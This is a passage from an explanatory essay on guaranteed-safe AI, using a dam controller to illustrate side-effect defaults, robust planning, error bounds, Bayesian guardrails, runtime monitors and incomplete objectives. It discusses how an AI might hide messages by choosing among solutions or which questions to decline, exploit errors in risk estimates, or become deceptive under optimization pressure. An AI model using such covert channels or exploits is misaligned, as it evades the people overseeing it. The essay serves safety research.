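The critic has the stronger argument about the word "guaranteed", because an expectation about training is not a proof and the agreed goals are themselves a way to influence people's minds. Dalrymple's restriction is still worth having. The dam's controller needs to communicate only about water, and a few numbers sent to the gates are much easier to check than a conversation.

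### Robots that install solar panels

In the same exchange, Dalrymple described a task he thought developers could probably specify without paralyzing the system. Robots would install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and would talk to people only through a highly structured script. He called such tasks valuable and ambitious but conceded that they might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

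Each restriction makes the verifier's work easier. The ban on damaging animals covers things that a camera can often recognize. The rule about structures permits attaching a clamp that someone can unscrew but forbids cutting through a beam. The script limits the robot's influence on people by limiting what it can say. If the script has 16 approved sentences, each sentence the robot speaks carries at most 4 bits, and people can read all 16 beforehand. A manipulative robot could still choose when to speak and to whom, but it would have few ways to influence people.

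The definition of "animals" would have to exclude worms, because digging post holes kills them, and a robot that recognizes dogs may not recognize a nest in the grass. More importantly, the example only lists what the robots must not damage. They could satisfy it and still block a drainage ditch if the specification doesn't count a ditch as a structure. A true default would forbid them to change the ditch unless someone had said they could.

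### Treating every unknown as locked

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, presented an algorithm that implements that default. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve opening a door, in some cases after moving a box that might hold something fragile. The user has not mentioned the carpet, the door or the box.

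The method applies to factored decision problems, in which a list of features describes each state of the world, such as the robot's location and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts the features into three groups:

- Free features, which it knows it may change.
- Locked features, which it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

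It then looks for the best policy that never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times, with later visits discounted, that the robot takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) the reward for doing so. The robot maximizes Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to the model's dynamics and the hard constraint that x(s, a) = 0 whenever s is forbidden.

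The robot may ask the user to unlock features, but asking about every one would be tedious, so it first works out which could matter. It plans as though every unknown feature were free to change and notes which ones the plan would change. It then locks those features in various combinations and plans again, repeating the process until no new features turn up. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant. The robot never needs to ask about the third box or the door that no good route uses.

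Here is the same method at the dam. The model now includes the hourly flow, which counts as changed if it ever leaves the usual range of 8 to 12 units, and the water temperature. It also includes the lights on the dam wall. All three are unknown, while the reservoir level is free. A newer turbine, fed from the cold bottom of the reservoir, earns slightly more than the usual one. The controller's options, compared with the old operator's practice, are these:

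| Plan | Unknown features it changes | Extra revenue per day |
|---|---|---|
| Old practice | none | 0 |
| Old releases through the newer turbine | temperature | 300 |
| New schedule through the usual turbine | hourly flow | 1,000 |
| New schedule through the newer turbine | hourly flow and temperature | 1,200 |

Without an answer, the controller must keep to the old practice, which keeps the fish alive. It never needs to ask about the lights. If it may ask about only one feature, Zhang and colleagues have it choose the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Asking about the temperature could lose it 1,000, if only the hourly flow turns out to be free, while asking about the hourly flow could lose it 300, if only the temperature turns out to be free, so it asks about the hourly flow.

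If the controller asks people downstream this question, someone who fishes there will probably say no, so the flow stays locked and the new schedule remains forbidden. If it asks only the dam's owner, who has never thought about fish, the owner may say yes, and the controller will then ruin the fishery. Whose permission should count is a political question. But the arrangement has an advantage over ordinary specification, because forgetting to ask about something does no harm. The temperature may matter even more to the fish than the flow does, and the controller leaves it alone because nobody has cleared it.

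The questions that matter most to the controller are those with the most revenue at stake, but a wrong answer to a different question may do more damage. The wording also limits the answers, so a fisherman who would accept 7 units an hour for one night has to choose between locking the flow and freeing it completely. Zhang and colleagues discuss finer permissions, including "revertible" features, which the robot may change if it restores them by the end. This permission suits a door, but it would be a mistake at the dam, where the controller could dry out the spawning beds during the day and restore the flow to 10 units every midnight.

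They tested their question-choosing algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It matched an exhaustive search and took less time. It beat a greedy shortcut most clearly when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few. These results show that the robot can choose its questions efficiently, but not whether people would answer them well, because the simulated user always knows which carpets matter.

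### When no permitted plan exists

The 2018 method for choosing questions assumes that the robot already has a safe way to do its job. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot may have none. It estimates how likely each feature is to be free, and tries to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one.

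Suppose the dam's controller has only two plans that would get the river through a long drought. Both lower the hourly flow, but one also cuts off a village's water intake and the other also draws cold water from the bottom of the reservoir. The controller assigns a 50% chance to being allowed to change the flow, and a 60% chance to being allowed each of the other two effects. It should ask about the flow first, because a no rules out both plans. This takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for a method that picks the plan most likely to be allowed and starts with the effect most likely to get a yes.

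If every plan fails, the robot tells the user that it cannot do the job safely. A robot in a corridor can then stand still, but a dam controller can't keep the flow constant, because it will change as the reservoir runs dry, whether or not anyone has permitted the change. Zhang and colleagues assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them, and list this as an assumption for future work to relax. They also assume that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on what happens to the others, but fish might survive surges or cold water and not both together.

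### Features that nobody represented

More basically, the method assumes that the robot already has the list of features and that the user understands it. The method locks every unknown feature, but a feature counts as unknown only if it is on the list and the robot doesn't know its status. The original dam model has no feature for the flow below the dam, so the controller would neither lock that flow nor ask about it. It would adopt the new schedule while still obeying the default.

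*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that pushes a box across a rug and dirties the rug, unaware that this is a side effect or that anyone minds. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) calls it practically impossible for designers to identify every such effect in advance, because people deploy agents in such varied settings.

Locking broad features close to the system's outputs reduces the danger. For example, locking the hourly flow protects the riverbanks as well as the fish, but it wouldn't stop a noisy gate from keeping the neighbors awake.

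Another remedy is to change the surroundings instead of the system, so that the same behavior does no damage. Engineers could build a small basin below the dam that holds 144 units. It would fill during the six hours of high releases and empty during the other 18, so the river beyond it would receive a steady 10 units an hour. The controller could then keep its profitable schedule without representing the fish, but somebody would have to know about the fishery before paying for the basin.

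## Uncertainty margins: planning for a model that is wrong

The basin below the dam holds 144 units, exactly what the new schedule needs. If the controller releases 36 units an hour at the peak instead of 34, 156 units flow into the basin over the six hours and 12 spill into the river. A careful engineer would dig a bigger basin. Similarly, an uncertainty margin leaves room in a proof's guarantee for the model to be wrong by a stated amount.

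The developer has to say how wrong the model might be. Depending on the method, this is a range of probabilities, an error rate, a limit on the size of a missing effect, or a set of rival theories.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Unlike someone betting on a fair die, someone betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents doesn't know the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

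The dam's operators face both kinds of uncertainty. A century of rainfall records gives reasonable odds of a wet week in March, but nobody knows the odds that the village upstream will decide to irrigate its fields. A Bayesian would assign that a probability anyway, say 20%, and revise it as evidence came in, but a proof that relies on the 20% is no more reliable than the guess behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both, so their formal definition lets a model return a credal set (a set of probability distributions).

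Suppose hydrologists agree only that the chance of a snowmelt surge tomorrow is between 1% and 10%. The credal set contains every distribution that puts the chance in that range. If a surge would flood the town under the planned release, a worst-case verifier calculates a flood risk of 10%. If the legal limit is 6%, the plan fails, although it would have passed if the verifier had used the midpoint of 5.5%.

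A nondeterministic model lists what might happen without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behavior because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. At the dam, the village's intake pipe might carry at most 3 units an hour. The model can then allow any draw from 0 to 3 units an hour at any time, so the engineers need to understand only the pipe, not the villagers' behavior.

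### The best policy against the worst model

A planner can also use such a set to choose a policy in the first place. Let 𝒫 be the set of models and ρ(π, P) the expected return of policy π if model P is right. The robust decision problem, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states it, is to find

π* ∈ argmax<sub>π</sub> min<sub>P∈𝒫</sub> ρ(π, P)

For each policy, the planner finds the model under which it does worst, and then picks the policy whose worst result is best.

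Suppose the reservoir has room for 180 more units and the controller must fix one release rate for the next 36 hours. One model forecasts an inflow of 10 units an hour, and the other forecasts 16. If the controller releases 10 and the inflow is 16, the reservoir gains 216 units and overflows. If it releases 12, the reservoir gains only 144, but the owner loses some revenue because electricity is cheap at the moment. The returns, in thousands, might be these:

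| Release | If inflow is 10 | If inflow is 16 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units an hour | 100 | −400 | −400 |
| 12 units an hour | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The robust choice is to release 12. A planner who gives the surge a probability p expects 100 − 500p from releasing 10, so they prefer 10 whenever p is below 2%. Choosing 12 costs this owner 10,000 each time the surge doesn't come.

With a credal set, the planner's choice depends on the set's limits. If p can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, releasing 10 has a worst expected return of 50, so the planner still chooses 12. If hydrologists can lower the upper limit to 1.5%, the worst expected return rises to 92.5 and the planner chooses 10. The town's protection therefore depends on whether the hydrologists have good grounds for their upper limit.

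Larger problems are hard to solve exactly. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is "rectangular", which lets the worst model differ from one state to the next. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this assumption throughout.

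At the dam, a rectangular set would let the inflow switch between 10 and 16 from hour to hour. Suppose the inflow is actually either 10 throughout or 16 throughout, and the controller can reset the gates every hour. After one reading of 10, it could safely stop preparing for a surge. But the rectangular set still allows the inflow to rise to 16, so a controller using it keeps taking precautions against a surge that can no longer happen. The guarantee still holds because the rectangular set includes both real possibilities.

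The shape of the set can matter a good deal. In one experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a policy designed for a single best-guess model had a worst-case return of 31.51 with one rectangular set and 35.63 with another, less conservative set. Planning for the worst case in the first set raised the worst-case return from 31.51 to 38.69, perhaps by giving up some return under other models in the set.

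### How often the model may be wrong

A credal set protects the town only if the truth lies inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps, allows for the possibility that it doesn't. For a year of daily steps, the bound gives:

| ε per day | Guarantee for one year |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.964 |
| 0.00001 | 0.996 |
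| 0.0000027 | 0.999 |

A model that is right on 999 days out of 1,000 supports a yearly guarantee of only 0.69. A yearly guarantee of 0.999, which regulators might demand, requires a daily error probability ε of about 2.7 in a million.

Strictly, ε has to limit the chance of an error on each day given that the model has been right so far. If it limits only the overall chance for each day, the chance of an error-free year could be as low as 0.635 (1 − 365 × 0.001), which happens if no two errors ever fall in the same year. But a wrong model doesn't always lead to a flood, so the town's chance of avoiding one may be much higher than the bound.

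Testing alone won't establish an ε of 2.7 in a million. If the model makes no errors in N independent and similar days, ε is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ten years of perfect forecasts therefore give an upper bound on ε of about 0.0008 and a yearly guarantee of 0.74. To reach 0.999, the operators would need about 3,000 years of perfect forecasts, and the river would have to stay the same throughout. Watching 1,000 dams for three years would give the same number of days, but those days would not be independent because a single drought can strike many dams at once.

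Physical arguments can do better than long records. An engineer who has measured the village's intake pipe can know without millennia of records that it can't carry 30 units. The developer can also make the model less specific so that it is wrong less often. A forecast of 8 to 12 units may fail several times a year and a forecast of 0 to 100 may never fail, but the verifier can prove much less from the wider forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and don't say how to estimate ε.

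### How control engineers bound missing dynamics

Control engineers have long designed controllers for machines they understand only approximately. They ask how strongly the part missing from the model could react to the controller. This strength is the missing part's gain, the largest ratio of its output signal to its input signal.

When the dam's gates move, for example, they send waves up the reservoir that the model doesn't include. The waves disturb the level gauge, and the controller responds by moving the gates again. By the small-gain theorem, this loop is stable if the gauge's response to the gates and the gates' response to the gauge are each stable on their own and the product of their gains is below 1.

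Suppose the controller, working with the reservoir as modeled, moves the gates by at most 0.5 units for each unit of disturbance at the gauge. Suppose also that the waves disturb the gauge by at most 1.2 units for each unit of gate movement. The product is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. An outside disturbance of size 10 can then come back as at most 6, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of at most

10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25

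If the waves' gain were 2.2, the product would be 1.1 and the theorem would no longer guarantee stability. The loop might still be stable, since the waves could cancel the disturbance, but the engineers couldn't rely on that. They could restore the guarantee by making the controller more sluggish. Lowering its gain to 0.3 would reduce the product to 0.66.

The engineers don't have to write down the equations of the waves, or even know that waves are the cause, but they do need evidence for the figure of 1.2. They typically get it by moving the gates up and down at many speeds and comparing the gauge readings with the model's predictions. They repeat the tests with the reservoir low and high and in different seasons. If the largest gain they find is 1.0, they might adopt 1.2 to be safe.

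This evidence is much better than a guess, but the tests establish only that the gain is at least 1.0. The engineers must still assume that nothing much worse happens at a speed or water level they didn't try. Physics can support that assumption, because waves lose energy to friction and can't grow without a source. A similar argument is harder to find for a village council or a market.

A model can also work well without such a bound. ARIA's Nora Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. According to Ammann, the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified limit on its error.

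### The Bayesian oracle

Choosing one model and one error rate ignores what the system could learn from its observations. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from many theories and weight each by how well it explains the data. They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the expert who correctly predicts a disaster. Listening to the most alarmed member is safe, but paralyzing if the committee includes cranks. They therefore listen to the most alarmed member who is still credible given the data.

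To decide who is credible, rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the total belief in itself and all the theories above it. Call the theories that remain K. If τ* is the true theory, P(τ*) its initial probability, H the harm, and x the proposed action with its context, then

P(H | x, τ*) ≤ max<sub>τ∈K</sub> P(H | x, τ)

holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ · P(τ*). A guardrail can use this bound to reject any action whose worst credible risk is too high.

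For example, the dam's controller might consider three theories about the snow, each with its own flood risk for a proposed release:

| Theory | Current belief | Flood risk |
|---|---|---|
| The snow has nearly gone | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Some snow remains | 0.07 | 2% |
| Deep snow remains | 0.03 | 60% |

The average risk is about 2%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the deep-snow theory and reports 2%, so it is no more cautious than using the average. With α = 0.02, it keeps that theory and reports 60%. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1%, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.0005. The guardrail would then still keep the deep-snow theory and reject the release unless people accept a 60% risk.

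Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of belief and predicted harm, which here is again the deep-snow theory. But this version guarantees safety only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give a number.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. They also assume exact Bayesian calculations, which are usually far too slow. The developer needs a source of data about harm instead of a formal definition, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to future work. They suggest that harm could be described in ordinary language, which different theories would interpret differently.

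This last idea might help the fishery. If harm means "serious damage to anything people value", a credible theory could predict that surges will kill fish, and their deaths would count as harm. The guardrail would then reject the new schedule even if most theories predicted no harm. But this works only if some theory on the list connects the releases to fish, and no theory built only from reservoir level, revenue and flood risk does.

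The experiment used a simpler world, a ten-armed "bandit", named after slot machines. Pulling an arm gives a random reward whose average depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls and compared several guardrails, including a "cheating" one that used the true theory.

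Small values of α prevented nearly all explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every arm and the agent earned little reward. Values near 1 allowed so many dangerous pulls that explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The version for independent data was about as cautious as a small α. Even the cheating guardrail failed when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull, because 25 such pulls carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion.

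The ten hidden values have 1,024 possible combinations, all equally likely at the start. For 95% confidence, the theorem therefore requires α below about 1 in 20,000. It gave no useful guarantee for the moderate settings that let the agent earn something. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. They also worry that the agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate risk estimate.

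### Scientist AI

Bengio has since made this kind of guardrail part of a larger plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It is intended partly to help people build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the Scientist AI's central component, a predictor that answers questions with probabilities.

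The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. The data distinguish established facts from claims people have made, so the predictor has to estimate whether a claim is true instead of repeating it. At deployment, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much an action would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with withholding the answer, measured as the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If withholding carries a 1% risk and acting carries 5%, the increase is about 1.65, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold. During a flood, withholding might carry a 40% risk, and the same guardrail would then let the dam's controller open the gates.

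The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, with invented figures, if the share is one in a billion and the factor is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not measure them.

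The theorem guarantees safety relative to the probabilities that the data and initial beliefs support, which may be wrong. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether those probabilities adequately reflect the hazards, and that honest mistakes from too little data are out of scope. For example, an honest predictor with no data about the river could give the fishery a high probability of surviving the dam. The designers also choose which event counts as harmful.

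### Monitors, backup controllers and short deployments

A margin works only while actual conditions stay within it. If the dam's model allows an inflow of 8 to 12 units and the gauge reads 16, the proof no longer applies, and the runtime monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest should switch to the backup controller.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that a system must both detect a broken assumption and work out what it means for safety. A self-driving car that notices fog, for example, must also work out how the fog affects safe driving. Similarly, inflows of 12.1 and 40 both violate the dam's assumption, but only the second calls for an evacuation warning. More broadly, Zou argues that a model can predict well without specifying the conditions under which a safety claim holds.

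The backup needs its own guarantee. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving it a shorter list of safety rules and a model with weaker assumptions. The backup also has to take over in time. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still rescue the system after the main controller's next action, not that the main controller will always be safe.

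Suppose the dam's gates take an hour to open, the inflow can reach 16 units an hour, and the main controller is releasing 2. The reservoir can then rise by 14 units in an hour. At each hourly check, the controller may continue only if the reservoir has room for 28 more units: 14 for the coming hour and 14 for the hour that the backup would need to open the gates. Starting with room for 180, the controller can continue for 11 hours, after which there is room for 26 and the backup takes over. The reservoir rises by at most another 14 units and then stops, leaving room for at least 12 more. The verifier never has to check more than two hours ahead, but it needs a sound limit on the inflow.

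Developers can also limit how long a system runs before someone must verify it again. With an ε of 0.001 a day, the guarantee is 0.97 for 30 days, compared with 0.69 for a year. But twelve such months in a row bring it back to about 0.70. Short deployments improve the yearly figure only if developers use the checks between them to find and fix errors, which lowers ε. Short deployments also make each proof easier, since the verifier has fewer steps to check.

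One critic, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This is unfair to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition holds, but it is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on such systems, sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several and remarked that the word doesn't suggest this.

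### Can anyone overapproximate human psychology?

Ammann's replies to critics rely on sound overapproximation, which lets a model be vague as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. She argues that a virus can't infect anyone if none of its proteins can help it through the membrane of a human cell, and that showing this doesn't require simulating a whole body. She accepts that such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

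The critic from the workshop thought it ridiculous to claim that anyone could produce overapproximations of the real world that are both sound and useful. Ammann had described guaranteed-safe AI as a way to handle systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A second critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

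A sound model of human behavior is easy to write, because it can assume that a person may do anything at any time. At the dam, this assumption causes no problem when applied to the villagers, since their pipe limits what they can take. But if the model includes an engineer who can open the emergency valve, "anything" includes flooding the town, and no controller can pass verification. To prove something useful, the developer must exclude some behavior, such as a sane engineer opening the valve for no reason, but a manipulative AI might be able to cause that behavior.

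The request for a specification is even harder to meet. A model might perfectly predict what people will do and still have no variable for whether someone has deceived them. For example, a voter may cast the same vote whether an AI manipulated them or honestly persuaded them.

Ammann mostly responds by restricting where the method applies. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and individual choices average out. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its solutions, she would require a proof that each solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If that is too strict, the developer could cap how much information the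 choice between solutions can carry.

If a problem has only one allowed answer, the AI can't send a message by choosing between equally good bolts. But many engineering problems have thousands of good solutions, and even with unique answers, an AI asked 1,000 questions could convey up to 1,000 bits by choosing which ones to decline. The second critic anticipated this kind of reply and asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to something broad, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

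The critics are right that no one has shown how to overapproximate psychology usefully, but their objection is weaker against a system that sends numbers to a set of gates. The first critic's other complaint also deserves an answer. It is that advocates describe well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but much more general AI when they argue that the world needs them.

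### A wide margin for the town and none for the fish

When the controller chose between releasing 10 and 12 units an hour, either choice happened to be safe for the fish. Suppose it can also alternate between high and low releases, and it runs three cycles of 34 units an hour for 3¾ hours followed by 2 an hour for 8¼ hours. Over the 36 hours it releases 432 units, the same as at a steady 12 an hour, and with an inflow of 16 an hour the reservoir never rises by more than 144 units. This plan earns 95,000 under either inflow model because it sells more power when prices are high.

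A robust planner prefers this plan because its worst case is 95 rather than 90. The town is just as safe as before, but the spawning beds dry out and the fish die. Adding inflow models of 5, 20 or 30 units might change which plan the planner chooses, but it would still compare plans only on revenue and floods. A smaller ε, a lower gain or a more cautious committee of theories wouldn't change that either, unless one of the theories includes the fish. The backup controller can make things worse, because its specification allows it to open the gates to 34 units to save the town.

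Margins can still help the fishery indirectly by making another default more reliable. Suppose the developer has limited the river's flow to between 8 and 12 units an hour, and tests show that the gates may release up to half a unit more or less than the controller orders. If the controller orders 8, the gates may release only 7.5. To keep the real flow within the limit, the verifier should accept only orders between 8.5 and 11.5.

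## Whether defaults prevent harm or move it out of sight

Accepting only orders between 8.5 and 11.5 units keeps the river's flow within its limit, but the controller can still seek profit in anything the limit doesn't cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed how this pressure affects the things an objective omits. They also proved that holding those things fixed, the simplest default, solves the problem in their model. Outside the model, this default may move the harm elsewhere.

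### Optimizing a partial list

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The results rest on these assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute of the state s.
- The attributes compete. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of one thing uses up some of a shared limit.
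- Each attribute i has a minimum, b<sub>i</sub>.
- The objective is a continuous, strictly increasing function of J attributes, with J < L. It never changes, and the robot has no other connection to what the person wants.
- The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and continues until it has pushed the objective as high as it will go.

According to their first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly to make room to raise a listed attribute. This would increase the objective, so the world had not yet settled.

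As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this may not be a bad outcome, because the person may gain more than they lose. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the person must lose. If, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded, then optimizing an incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to any given level, provided that an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse. Diminishing returns are a typical cause. If one unit of power always made up for one unit lost by the river, the condition would fail, and the robot could trade one for the other forever without making the person worse off.

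I would question the second assumption first. Some unlisted things don't compete with the listed ones. For example, a full reservoir may suit both the power company and the people who swim in it, in which case a controller that optimizes only for power also benefits the swimmers. The theorem still applies to unlisted things that do compete with listed ones.

### Ten units of water

Suppose a pipe carries the water used for power past the fishery and returns it to the river further down, so that the dam has two competing attributes. Each hour, 10 units of water can be divided between power (x) and the stretch of river with the fish (y), and neither amount can be negative. The objective includes only x, while the true value is √x + √y. At first, x and y are each 4, and the remaining 2 units serve neither purpose.

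If the controller takes the spare water first and then starts on the river's share, this is what happens:

| Power x | River y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The true value rises at first, so an incomplete objective can look like a success. It begins to fall at (6, 4), but the power figures keep improving until (10, 0). The true value stops falling at 3.16 because the amount of water in the river can't go below zero. The unlimited losses in the second theorem require an unlisted attribute that can get much worse than that.

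The result also depends on the starting point. If people started at (2, 2), worth 2.83, the same ruthless controller would leave them better off at (10, 0), even though the river would run dry.

Listing more attributes doesn't necessarily help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the scores on these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. An even split gives each attribute a score of 5, for a total of 20. If the designers list any two attributes and the other two fall to 0, the best total is 14.1.

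### Holding the unlisted attributes fixed

The remedy is to let the robot optimize the listed attributes only in ways that leave every unlisted attribute at its starting value. The designer also has to make the objective the true utility with the unlisted attributes fixed at those values. In the dam example, this objective is √x + √4, or √x + 2. While y stays at 4, the objective equals the true utility, so any gain in one is a gain in the other.

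With the river held at 4 units, the controller can take only the spare water. It stops at (6, 4), worth 4.45, just short of the 4.47 for the best possible division, (5, 5). In this case, the default prevents the whole loss without requiring anyone to say how much the river is worth.

An objective with one attribute is easy to get right, but with several, the designer has to know how they trade off. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent that buys ingredients on a budget. Its objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for each. Under some weightings, the plan that scores best still sacrifices satisfaction completely.

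Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the robot has to avoid affecting a set of attributes that is presumably large and unknown, which is difficult in practice. They cite early work on impact measures, which instead limits changes to the overall state of the world, and expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

This difficulty is hard to see in the water case because the model includes y even though the objective does not. A gauge in the river measures y, so a verifier can check that it is still 4. A cap of 6 on power would protect the fish without a gauge, but only if the other 4 units reach them.

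They also consider letting the person revise the objective regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can improve the outcome by listing whatever currently matters most at the margin. At (6, 4), another unit adds more value in the river than in power, so the person lists the river and then stops the robot at (5, 5). Combining these reviews with a rule that holds unlisted attributes fixed leads to the best possible state. But the model assumes that the person sees the whole state, including the fish, at every review.

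### Newer work on omitted goals

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the result on omitted features to general-purpose AI. It argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on how hard a system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It gives conditions under which nearly any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and an agent with the right limit on its capabilities does some good, much like a controller that stops at (6, 4).

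Staying near a trusted policy doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies training that multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and a larger λ keeps the new model closer to the base. It includes a case where a reward that looked predictive in training lowers the rate of acceptable answers. In a simple version with invented numbers, the base model gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and a faulty reward scores the good one 0.5 and the bad one 1.5. With λ = 1, the share of good answers falls from 50% to 27%. Raising λ to 10 keeps the model closer to the base and makes the loss smaller, but the share still falls to 47.5%.

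Some experimental evidence fits the theorem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. However, the audiences weren't real, and an instruction is a much weaker default than an enforced limit.

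Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test on a guaranteed-safe system. The test would need a controller that a verifier has proved safe in a model without the fishery, and a fuller simulator that tracks what happens to the fish, the neighbors and the other power plants under each default. For now, the closest evidence comes from real dams, where people have limited water releases and studied what else changed.

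Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon, is the best documented of these. Until 1990 its operators could vary the flow almost freely between 1,000 cubic feet per second and the turbines' maximum of about 33,000. Rules adopted in 1996 set a minimum of 5,000 at night and 8,000 by day, a normal maximum of 25,000, and limits on how fast and how much the flow could change. The US Department of the Interior (DOI) later compared seven sets of rules for the next 20 years in the *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2016).

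No AI was involved, and the people who wrote these limits knew what they wanted to protect. Most of the figures are also forecasts, and they cover only the harms somebody thought to model.

### Harm in finer variables than the default measures

A limit on the daily mean allowed the new schedule, and it can also undo the remedy in the water case. If the river gets 0 units for half the day and 8 for the other half, its mean flow is still 4, but its average value falls from 2 to (√0 + √8)/2, or 1.41. With power at 6, the total value is 3.86, less than the total of 4.00 before the controller was introduced.

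The Glen Canyon rules have a gap of this kind. They limit the mean flow in each hour, but the power plant adjusts its output from moment to moment to keep the grid stable. The plant can therefore schedule the lowest permitted flow and still release less than that for part of the hour. Even the rules for steady flow allow this. DOI doesn't report any harm from these fluctuations, so this example doesn't show that the gap causes harm.

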